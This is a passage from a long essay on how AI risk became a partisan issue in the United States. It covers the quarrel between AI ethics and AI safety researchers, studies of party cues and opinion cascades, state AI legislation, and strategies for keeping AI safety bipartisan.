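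The objection to the movement's money doesn't depend on eugenics either. Gebru says that a decade earlier she could ignore people who talked about AI and extinction, because they were on the fringe of her field. Then effective altruists put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies such as Anthropic, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. Her reaction is a clear case of backlash. Crary adds that tax exemptions for large foundations take money from public funds that voters could otherwise have decided how to spend. She called the suspected fraud at FTX "a sideshow", because she would object to the arrangement even if every donor were honest.

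### AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the industry. They worked in the field usually called AI ethics, which studies harm from systems already in use, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. They thought the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage companies were already doing.

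*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers see the safety camp as rich, homogeneous and too willing to attach probabilities to imagined events. Safety researchers complain that the ethics camp ridicules them, for instance by calling language models "spicy autocorrect", a description that seems less apt since the attack on Hugging Face. Bristow and colleagues think much of the quarrel comes from one factual disagreement, over how likely AI is to escape human control. They also object to using "safety" to refer only to extinction, because that excludes harms such as a biased police algorithm misidentifying people.

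Prominent figures in the safety camp have made the quarrel worse. When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro, *Whose Safety?*, 2026). In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, argues that governments have to deal with both present and future risks.

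### Testing the distraction argument

If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, reading about it should make them worry less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

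Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group.

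| | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 (US) | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.*

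Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But a survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage.

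Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Because the conferences grew, the number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Safety research evidently didn't shrink ethics research, although ethics research might have grown faster without it.

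Most of the safety papers aren't about extinction, either. Nearly three-quarters of them concern the inner workings of models, attempts to break their safeguards, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 deal mainly with topics such as deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Silva and Oduro's own complaint is that the field ignores people. Among safety papers, 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none names Black communities. They read only titles and abstracts, and their definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, which explains part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because they also checked the vocabulary of race-focused papers in both fields and found only three that described racial harm as a matter of safety.

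### Attempts at a bridge

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Yet by the study's keyword count, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had touched on both fields, so the subjects overlap more than the collaborations do. Roytburg and Miller propose joint research programmes and conferences. An obvious place to start is the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions, which both camps study under different names.

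*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI already in use can worsen existential risks by damaging the societies that have to manage them. If that is right, longtermists have their own reasons to care about present harms. Some companies have begun to address both kinds of harm together. Silva and Oduro note that Nvidia's and Cohere's AI safety frameworks cover discrimination, although most companies' frameworks don't.

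AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus of AI policy. In its 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter but object to treating AGI as inevitable, presenting personal guesses as measured probabilities, and treating survival as a neutral goal that outweighs everything else. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations makes any violation of a living person's rights count for less. They would rather have governments assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and they point to their own work on election misinformation from chatbots in Germany and Switzerland.

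Müller and Spielkamp define longtermism in its strong version, as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Their point about rights is a good objection to that version. But they are wrong that genuine dialogue is impossible until longtermists give up their calculations, because plenty of people fear AI without making such calculations.

Left-wing critics also suspect that AI companies like talk of extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. They reason that business will continue unless AI escapes human control, in which case everyone will be dead and profits won't matter. But laws proposed to address extinction risk can threaten profits, which is presumably why Andreessen's firm spends money opposing them.

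### What the left shares with the right

Critics on the left and right both distrust rich funders and experts whom nobody elected. Torres calls longtermism a "secular religion", while Andreessen calls people who fear AI a cult. Müller and Spielkamp, like critics on the right, object to foundation-funded staff in Congress. They cite a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

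Critics of longtermism disagree about whom its money serves. Müller and Spielkamp wrote in 2025 that longtermism fitted well with political activity allied to Silicon Valley, especially that of the Trump administration. A year later, the Pentagon was campaigning against effective altruism by name. Gebru and Torres group accelerationists such as Andreessen with the people he attacks.

The largest difference is over regulation. Andreessen and the administration want fewer rules for AI companies. AlgorithmWatch wants governments to hold those companies to account now, and Brennan notes that Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. Bristow and colleagues find that the ethics and safety camps back many of the same policies despite their quarrel. A left-wing critic can therefore despise longtermism and still support a bill that longtermists helped to write, whereas the administration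 is hostile to both.

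## The view that party competition divides any cause that grows large enough

Andreessen and Crary attack longtermism for nearly opposite reasons, so their reasons may matter less than they seem to. Some political scientists explain partisan division mainly by how parties compete, whatever the issue. In their account, politicians look for issues that set them apart, voters adopt the opinions of politicians they trust, and an issue that began as nonpartisan becomes tied to one party. If they are right, a large campaign against AI catastrophe would have divided Americans regardless of who founded it or whether technology investors objected.

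Party competition can't explain the whole backlash, because critics such as Crary and Gebru weren't running for office. It is a more promising explanation for the split in September 2026, when Republican leaders backed Trump's dismissal of AI risk and Democrats called on Congress to act.

### Following the party

Voters often copy politicians they trust, and can do so without noticing. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, showed this with two invented welfare policies. In the first experiment, 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong feelings about welfare, each read a fake newspaper report about one of the policies.

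The generous policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The harsh one paid $250 a month, with partial medical insurance and a lifetime limit of 18 months. The first was more generous than any real American programme at the time, and the second was harsher. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy. The other half read the reverse. The table shows the students' average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

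| | Generous policy | Harsh policy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 5.70 |
| Liberals, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, Republicans in favour | 6.13 | 4.86 |
| Conservatives, Democrats in favour | 2.38 | 3.00 |

Liberals liked a harsh policy from their own party far more than a generous one from the other party. The party labels reversed the preference they otherwise had. In a second experiment, liberals who read no labels rated the generous policy 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31.

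The students in the first experiment rated the details of the policy as a much stronger influence on their opinions (5.71 out of 7) than the beliefs of a typical Democrat or Republican (3.25). Party labels don't seem to have made people read less carefully. In a third experiment, conservatives who saw the labels remembered about as many details of the policy as those who didn't.

These were small groups of committed partisans at university, and the fake reports also quoted politicians giving reasons. Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous policy still lowered support for it, from 5.20 to 4.07, but by less than the fuller report had. The quoted reasons may therefore have produced part of the original effect through ordinary persuasion.

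Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, studied responses to a real leader, Trump, who had made both conservative and liberal statements about policy. They tested whether Republicans would follow him in either direction, and many did. The most likely to follow were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, more surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives. Someone who accepts a liberal policy because Trump proposed it is showing loyalty to a person or a party, even if they call themselves conservative.

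Cohen expected party cues to matter most when an issue is ambiguous and relevant to the party, and to matter little on abortion, where people already know what they think. AI risk was very ambiguous when Trump called it a hoax, since few voters had a settled opinion about superintelligence.

NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), however, describes a study in which people relied less on their party when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen's students, by contrast, had plenty of information and followed their party anyway, perhaps because Cohen had selected such strong partisans. Explaining plainly what an AI bill requires may help ordinary voters more than asking them to forget about party.

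### What parties gain by disagreeing

Even if voters copy politicians, that doesn't explain why the politicians disagree. Dragu and Fan, in *The politics of polarization*, built a mathematical model of an election in which parties compete by drawing voters' attention to particular issues. In the model, a party gains by promoting issues on which it differs from its opponent, but not issues on which the parties agree, whether voters themselves are divided or mostly agree.

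A candidate who promises safety tests for AI can win votes by talking about them only if the opponent hasn't promised them too. If both have, a voter who cares about the tests has no reason to prefer either candidate. Advocates of a bipartisan cause therefore have to choose between keeping both parties' support and getting candidates to campaign on it.

The model also suggests that evidence from campaigns overstates how universal division is. If politicians campaign mostly on issues that divide them, anyone who follows campaigns will see far more of those issues than of the ones on which parties agree.

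Parties also prefer to campaign on issues they "own", meaning those on which voters trust them more than their opponents. *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* describes a conflict between wanting to make favourable issues seem more important and needing to tell sympathetic voters where the party stands on issues that are already important. A party that would rather talk about something else may therefore have to take a position on AI once enough voters worry about it.

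At first, AI was not clearly either American party's issue. It could have become a matter of consumer protection, which usually favors Democrats, or of military strength, which usually favors Republicans. Once one party links AI to one of its own issues, the other has a reason to resist.

### Disliking the cure and doubting the disease

People sometimes deny a problem exists because they dislike the usual remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three about the environment and one about crime. In one, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated a proposed response. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the response was a carbon tax or some other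 regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for instance through green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

Liberals did something similar when the subject was crime, so the pattern isn't limited to conservatives and science. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

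The 33-point difference among Republicans would probably be smaller outside a laboratory. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so each of the two percentages probably comes from a few dozen people. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) later tested the ten most-cited strategies for communicating about climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several environmental attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. A new message about AI would probably change conservative opinion by an amount closer to these than to 33 points.

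Solution aversion could still matter if people hear a problem paired with the same solution for years. A conservative who hears about AI risk only from people proposing a federal licensing agency has a motive to doubt the risk. A liberal might react the same way if the usual proposal were to put the Pentagon in charge of advanced AI.

### Disagreeing about whether an issue matters

Parties can also divide over how important a problem is, which Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) call issue salience polarisation in *Solution spillover*. They argue that it can affect problems with no obvious ideological content when people repeatedly hear about them alongside an ideological solution.

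Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, which accompanies an interview with Kafka and Campbell, gives the example of childhood obesity. Hardly anyone is in favour of it, but it became harder to discuss across party lines once Michelle Obama championed changes to school lunches. Kafka and Campbell think that people who hate a remedy play down the problem it would solve ("solution aversion"), while people who love the remedy exaggerate the problem ("solution attraction").

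People can disagree about priorities for several reasons. Lauderdale and Blumenau, in *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, distinguish between how bad a problem is for each person affected, how common it is, and whether government can do anything about it. Two voters might agree that an AI-designed pandemic would be terrible and is fairly likely, but give it different priority because only one of them trusts the government to prevent it.

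Voters in both parties can support safety tests equally in a poll and still be divided in this way. If only one party's voters would punish a politician for opposing the tests, legislators in the other party can vote against the tests without losing their own voters' support.

### A cascade worked by hand

People also take cues from ordinary members of their own party, which can settle the party's position almost by accident. For example, two parties might each have ten members, five who privately favour safety tests for AI and five who oppose them. The members speak one at a time and hear the others in their own party. Each says what they think unless one side already leads by two or more, in which case they go along with that side.

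The table compares two orders of speaking. Counts show the number in favour first.

| | Private views of the first four speakers | Count after each | What the last six say | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order, Party A | for, against, for, for | 1–0, 1–1, 2–1, 3–1 | for | 9–1 |
| First order, Party B | against, for, against, against | 0–1, 1–1, 1–2, 1–3 | against | 1–9 |
| Second order, Party A | against, for, against, against | 0–1, 1–1, 1–2, 1–3 | against | 1–9 |
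| Second order, Party B | for, against, for, for | 1–0, 1–1, 2–1, 3–1 | for | 9–1 |

In the first speaking order, supporters of the tests lead by two in Party A after four speeches. The last six members then all speak in favour, although four of them privately disagree. Opponents get ahead early in Party B, and the party comes out against the tests. In the second speaking order, the parties swap positions, even though the same 20 people hold the same private opinions. The parties' deepest values therefore don't explain either result.

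However, if the order of speakers is random, a cascade is as likely to put the two parties on the same side as on opposite sides. Each outcome happens about 38% of the time. In the remaining 24%, at least one party never has a lead of two and stays evenly split. For parties to divide more than 38% of the time, politicians must have a reason to differ or voters must dislike agreeing with the other party.

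### Ten parallel worlds

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments that looked for cascades among Democrats and Republicans. The experiments had 4,581 participants in total and used 20 statements on which neither party had a strong position, covering subjects such as robot lawyers, licences for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies.

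The researchers randomly divided the participants in each experiment into ten groups, or "worlds", of about 230 people. Participants didn't know that other worlds existed. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far, and their own answers updated what the next person saw. In the other two worlds, they answered without this information.

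In the first experiment, the parties in the two uninformed worlds didn't differ significantly on any statement. In the eight informed worlds, the average gap between parties was 29 percentage points among strong partisans and 21 among weaker ones, compared with about 10 in the uninformed worlds. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree differed between worlds. In one world, most Democrats accepted a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, but in four others the parties' positions were reversed.

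The first ten people to answer strongly influenced which party took which side. Their answers correlated at 0.67 with the gap between the parties among later participants. The gap in the uninformed worlds, which reflects how much each party liked the statement to begin with, correlated with that later gap at only 0.18. Squaring these correlations shows that the early answers account for about 45% of the variation in the later gap, and the gap in the uninformed worlds accounts for about 3%.

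This result was weaker in the second experiment. Participants could win $100 by predicting which party would agree with a statement, and they first had to choose an explanation for their party's position. The correlation for early movers fell to 0.42, while the correlation for the statement's original appeal rose to 0.69. Macy and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks made people think about the statement itself rather than the crowd. They conclude that a party's position becomes unpredictable when social influence is stronger than the statement's own appeal.

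The experiments are better evidence about which party takes which side than about whether parties must divide. Participants saw only which party was *more* likely to agree. If 80% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans accepted a statement, the screen would mark it as Democratic, giving a loyal Republican a reason to reject it. The design therefore built in some of the rivalry that the simple cascade lacks. Macy and colleagues defend this as realistic, because people usually know which party backs an idea but not how popular it is within each party. News coverage that stresses party differences could have the same effect.

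In real politics, the first people to take a position are often famous. Macy and colleagues cite President Nixon, whose wage and price controls in 1971 led many Republican voters to reverse their opinion of such controls. A president who had embraced AI safety in 2025 might similarly have made it a Republican cause. But presidents have reasons for the positions they take. Trump had allies and donors who opposed regulation, so his position was easier to predict than the answers of ten strangers in an online survey.

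### How AI bills divided state legislators

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied this process in American state legislatures, where lawmakers were debating AI before most voters had heard much about it. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, then examined bills that passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four things that can set off a partisan fight:

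- how legislators define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which existing policy field, or "subsystem", the issue joins

The bills, all of which became law, show how much the outcome could vary.

| Bill | Main problem | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Secret algorithms | Public access to documents and data | Unanimous |
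| Illinois 2019, AI in video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the 2019 law | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Self-testing and reporting | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Pause on new purchases by police and schools | Bipartisan, with Republicans split |

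The Idaho bill began as an attempt to stop racial bias by demanding proof that the software was free of it. Opponents disputed that the problem existed, and the bill barely got through committee. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then dropped the demand for proof and asked only that people be able to see inside the "black box". An overwhelmingly Republican legislature passed it unanimously. The bill also had support from the bail industry, whose trade association helped draft the restrictions. The software threatened the industry's business by helping courts release defendants without bail.

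In Colorado, the witnesses seem to have affected whether legislators voted by party. Fourteen representatives of insurers and other businesses opposed the insurance bill or demanded large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The dispute was a familiar kind for legislators, and they voted by party. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one, even though its pause on purchases was a stronger measure than the insurance bill's reporting requirement.

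Jacobson and colleagues call the more successful sponsors' strategy "subsystem shopping". AI doesn't belong naturally to any one policy field, so a sponsor can try to attach a bill to a field where the parties get along. Colorado's supporters presented facial recognition as a matter for schools as well as police. In Idaho, a civil liberties lawyer reminded legislators of the state's earlier trouble with an algorithm used in Medicaid decisions, which made the bill look like a general check on government technology rather than another argument about crime.

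The survey found a similar mix of agreement and division. Democratic and Republican legislators were about equally likely to want regulation to start immediately, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The gap was also wide on police use of AI, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

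Only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators who received the survey answered it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. About 43 respondents were Democrats. Even in a random sample of that size, a result near 50% could be off by 15 points either way. The survey is therefore large enough to detect a 33-point gap over policing, but the absence of a detectable gap on other questions is weak evidence that the parties agreed.

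The five votes in the case studies can't show whether the definition of the problem, the requirement or the witnesses mattered most, because these often changed together. Jacobson and colleagues also looked only at laws that passed, so they excluded any bill that partisanship blocked.

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was shallow. Republicans may have accepted a notice requirement to avoid stricter rules, and Democrats may have accepted it as a first step towards them. If so, a fight was likely as soon as anyone proposed something stronger. That supports the view that a cause divides the parties as it grows, since an issue that matters more attracts stronger proposals and better-organised lobbyists. But Jacobson and colleagues also argue that sponsors' choices kept several bills out of party conflict, so they don't treat the timing or severity of a split as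 fixed.

### Causes that didn't divide the parties

Some large causes, such as disability rights, have kept support in both parties. The Americans with Disabilities Act affected employers, shops and public transport throughout the country and imposed real costs on businesses, yet it passed the Senate by 91 votes to 6 in 1990. Democrats controlled Congress, and a Republican president signed it.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison. According to Jacobson and colleagues, 47 states considered around 650 bills about them between 2017 and 2022, and about 60 passed. Yet in the survey, similar shares of Democratic and Republican legislators (28% and 31%) thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Many of the bills dealt with technical matters such as testing and licences, which may explain why the parties didn't divide. Even so, the case is evidence against the idea that attention alone divides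 parties.

Someone who believes division is inevitable can reasonably reply that American parties have become more hostile since 1990. They can also always reply that these causes hadn't grown large enough, but that makes the claim impossible to test unless they say in advance how large is large enough. A more modest version, that growing causes face strong pressure to divide, fits the evidence better.

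*The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) finds that some Republicans and Democrats have polarised while others haven't. Those who polarised moved on whole areas of policy rather than one issue at a time, and Republicans polarised on race earlier than Democrats did. AI safety might therefore divide voters most sharply if they come to see it as part of a larger, familiar dispute, such as the one over government regulation.

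### Real differences in values and interests

Party cues also can't explain every division, because some people care deeply about the issue itself. Macy and colleagues say that religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on reproductive rights. A voter who thinks abortion is murder won't change sides just because ten other voters gave their opinions first.

The political scientist Kyle Saunders thinks the usual account of how American parties sorted themselves after the 1960s gives politicians too much credit. In *AIPolitics 18*, he contrasts two explanations. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party leaders took opposing positions on race and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued that voters contributed at least as much. Many already held fairly consistent liberal or conservative views, and they moved to the party that suited them once the parties' positions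 became clear.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If leaders drive the process, Trump could make concern about AI a Democratic cause just by mocking it. If voters sort themselves, people who already distrust powerful companies or fear for their jobs will keep worrying about AI, and some may reconsider their party instead. Saunders points out that AI already divides politicians within both parties. On the right, Hawley and Bannon oppose Vance and Sacks, and on the left, Sanders opposes more industry-friendly Democrats. He cautions that this is truer of politicians and donors than of ordinary voters, who have ranked AI well below inflation and health care.

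Material interests could also produce a real division. Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI. A significant portion of respondents expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers rather than help them. These people were more likely to support policies that delay job losses than policies that help workers adapt, and their beliefs already lined up with their politics. A politician who took up their cause would be using an existing division rather than creating one. But the survey doesn't show where the division came from, since people may have learned from their party whom to blame.

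Experts seem to be divided over existential risk for reasons other than party competition. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

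Podcast guests aren't typical voters, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be their actual reasons. But if the experts' dispute is about forecasts, it would be odd to explain a party split on AI risk by saying that one party's voters care less about human survival. Most voters can't evaluate a forecast about superintelligence and have to rely on someone they trust, which is when Cohen expected party cues to be strongest.

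## The case for keeping AI safety out of party politics

If voters rely on party leaders to judge AI risk, advocates have a strong reason to stop the parties from taking opposite sides. They have another reason in the United States, where procedural rules let a determined minority party block most of what the AI safety movement wants.

| Measure | What it needs | How an opposing party can stop or undo it |
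|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's signature | The next president revokes it |
| Federal law | A House majority, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature | 41 senators block it, or a president vetoes it |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | 34 senators vote against it, or a later president withdraws |

Each party normally holds at least 41 Senate seats, so a party that saw AI safety as the other side's cause could block new laws even after losing an election. Winning an election isn't enough to pass laws either. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November 2026, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029.

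Executive orders are quicker than legislation but much less durable. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. If every presidential election were a coin toss between a party that would keep such an order and one that would revoke it, the order would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving three elections.

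A treaty with China to slow AI development would almost certainly need votes from both parties, because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Ordinary laws that only one party supports sometimes last. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without any Republican votes and survived years of attempts to repeal it. But Democrats had briefly held the 60 Senate seats needed to overcome a filibuster, which is rare.

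### Pulling the rope sideways

The best-known advice on avoiding party conflict comes from *Policy Tug-O-War*, a 2007 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson. He pictures policy as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, one for each feature of the law that could change. Political arguments are about very few of them, such as whether taxes should be higher or lower. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in congressional votes.

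Hanson compares these few dimensions to ropes in a tug-of-war. One more person pulling on a rope barely moves it, and that person has little reason to think they know better than others which way it should go. He advises pulling the rope sideways instead. For example, someone interested in taxes could set aside the overall rate and the share the rich pay, and work on what the government taxes. Few people will resist, because most haven't thought about that question.

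Whether the government should regulate companies more is one of the oldest disputes in American politics. Legal protection for lab employees who report dangers mostly avoids that dispute. So does a confidential database where AI companies would report accidents and near misses, like the one airline crews already use. A legislator can support either one without deciding how much regulation the industry needs.

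Hanson admits that sideways proposals struggle to win support or attention. People try to work out which side a proposal is on, and if they can't, they suspect its author of being on the other side. His advice is also meant for people secure enough in their positions to say what they like, and few congressional staffers are.

The bigger difficulty for AI safety is that its most important proposals fall along the existing partisan divide over regulation. A law that forbids a company to release a model until it passes a safety test is more regulation, however its sponsors describe it. Hanson's method of seeking policies outside such divides suits people who think modest improvements in information and preparation would help a lot, but it offers much less to someone who thinks only a halt to development will prevent extinction.

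### One cause at a time

The forum essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should stay out of other political causes. It accepts that they can't avoid politics altogether, since they ask governments to regulate computing power, make the world's richest companies liable for harm and sign treaties with rivals. In its example, an astronomer has found an asteroid with an even chance of striking Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and appears on television, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to question whether the asteroid is a real threat.

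The essay calls the positions that the mission requires "load-bearing" and the rest "hobby politics". Licensing of AI developers is load-bearing, while opinions on immigration, feminism, the Middle East and housing in San Francisco are hobbies. Every hobby opinion drives away some people who might have agreed about AI, and the whole movement bears the cost. The essay proposes three rules:

- Safety organisations should take no official position on anything except AI, and should endorse candidates only over AI safety, if at all.
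- The more public someone's role in the movement, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay includes the last rule because, in its view, a universal message probably won't be enough. Climate campaigners had a universal message, but the industries that stood to lose from climate policy still managed to present it as a left-wing project.

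Readers of the essay raised good objections, including that the left already wants to restrain AI companies, while "beat China" rhetoric on the right mostly speeds up the race. On this view, avoiding the left was a harmful mistake, because many safety-minded people then had no suspicion of commercial motives when the labs offered them jobs. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which is a poor basis for an alliance over AI's power. The author also named Republicans who worry about AI, including Hawley, Senator Marsha Blackburn and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis.

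Another reader pointed out that many people in the movement see their causes as connected. For example, someone who thinks AI risk comes from society's failure to coordinate will see better political institutions as relevant to reducing that risk.

The rules also partly conflict with each other. A conservative champion is useful because other conservatives recognise him as one of their own, partly by his opinions on issues like immigration. If everyone in a public role keeps quiet about such issues, a movement whose members mostly lean left will still look left-wing, and its few conservatives will be harder to spot. The essay also doesn't measure how much support the movement loses when a public figure voices an unrelated political opinion. An experimenter could do so by showing voters the same warning about AI from speakers with and without unrelated political posts.

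### Advice from environmentalism

American environmentalism had strong support in both parties as late as the 1980s, and some advocates have studied its later history for lessons. Their main lesson is to make allies in both parties early, including staff, think tanks and rising politicians as well as famous names. They think environmentalists erred by neglecting promising Republicans while working with Al Gore and other Democrats.

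They also warn against mission creep, the gradual adoption of goals outside a movement's original purpose, especially the goals of its current allies. This supports the second-cause argument, because fewer people agree with a movement about pollution, abortion and Israel than about pollution alone.

Their third piece of advice, to keep working with a party that is drifting away, is harder to follow. Campaigners who conclude that an issue is already partisan tend to give up on the unfriendly side, which makes the division worse. For AI safety in late 2026, following the advice means continuing to visit Republican offices after the president has called the risk a hoax.

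Some of the advice concerns bills. A badly designed proposal that loses gives opponents something to rally against, and local issues produce unusual alliances more easily than national ones. Following all of this advice would slow advocates down, because they would spend time on offices that mostly refuse them and hold back bills that weren't ready. The advice also comes from one country's environmental movement, which faced well-funded opponents whatever it did. Nobody can know how much better that movement would have done if it had been more careful.

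### Quiet expert advice

For years, the AI safety movement spoke mainly to experts and officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes how rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money also helped train people for jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

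Center for AI Policy's *Bill Endorsements* gives an example of this work in Congress. The advocacy group offered to review any office's draft AI legislation and suggest changes discreetly. It also endorsed bills from both parties, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Legislators can use such help without taking a public position, and an adviser who attacks neither party can keep working with both.

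Officials can also ignore quiet advice because voters won't punish them for it. After ten years of elite persuasion, the public still ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. Whittlestone recommends preparing laws for a moment when political interest rises, perhaps after a serious accident. That is sensible, but it leaves the timing to chance, and the moment may come too late if dangerous systems arrive within two years.

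Discretion also looks bad once somebody exposes it. Critics on both left and right came to see the foundation-funded fellows in congressional offices as a scandal, partly because most people first heard of them from journalists.

Quiet advice is nonpartisan only if both parties receive it. A senator who wants to pass a bill usually has to find supporters in the other party, but a president can issue an executive order alone. Some advocates now think the movement was wrong to put so much effort into Biden's executive order on AI, because many Republicans then came to see its ideas as part of his record.

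### Sponsors from both parties

Recruiting a sponsor from each party gives legislators on both sides someone they trust to vouch for a bill. Congress began that way on AI in 2024, when House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. When NOTUS later tried to record every member's views, it found them strikingly partisan, so the task force evidently hadn't settled the issue for the other 400 or so members of the House.

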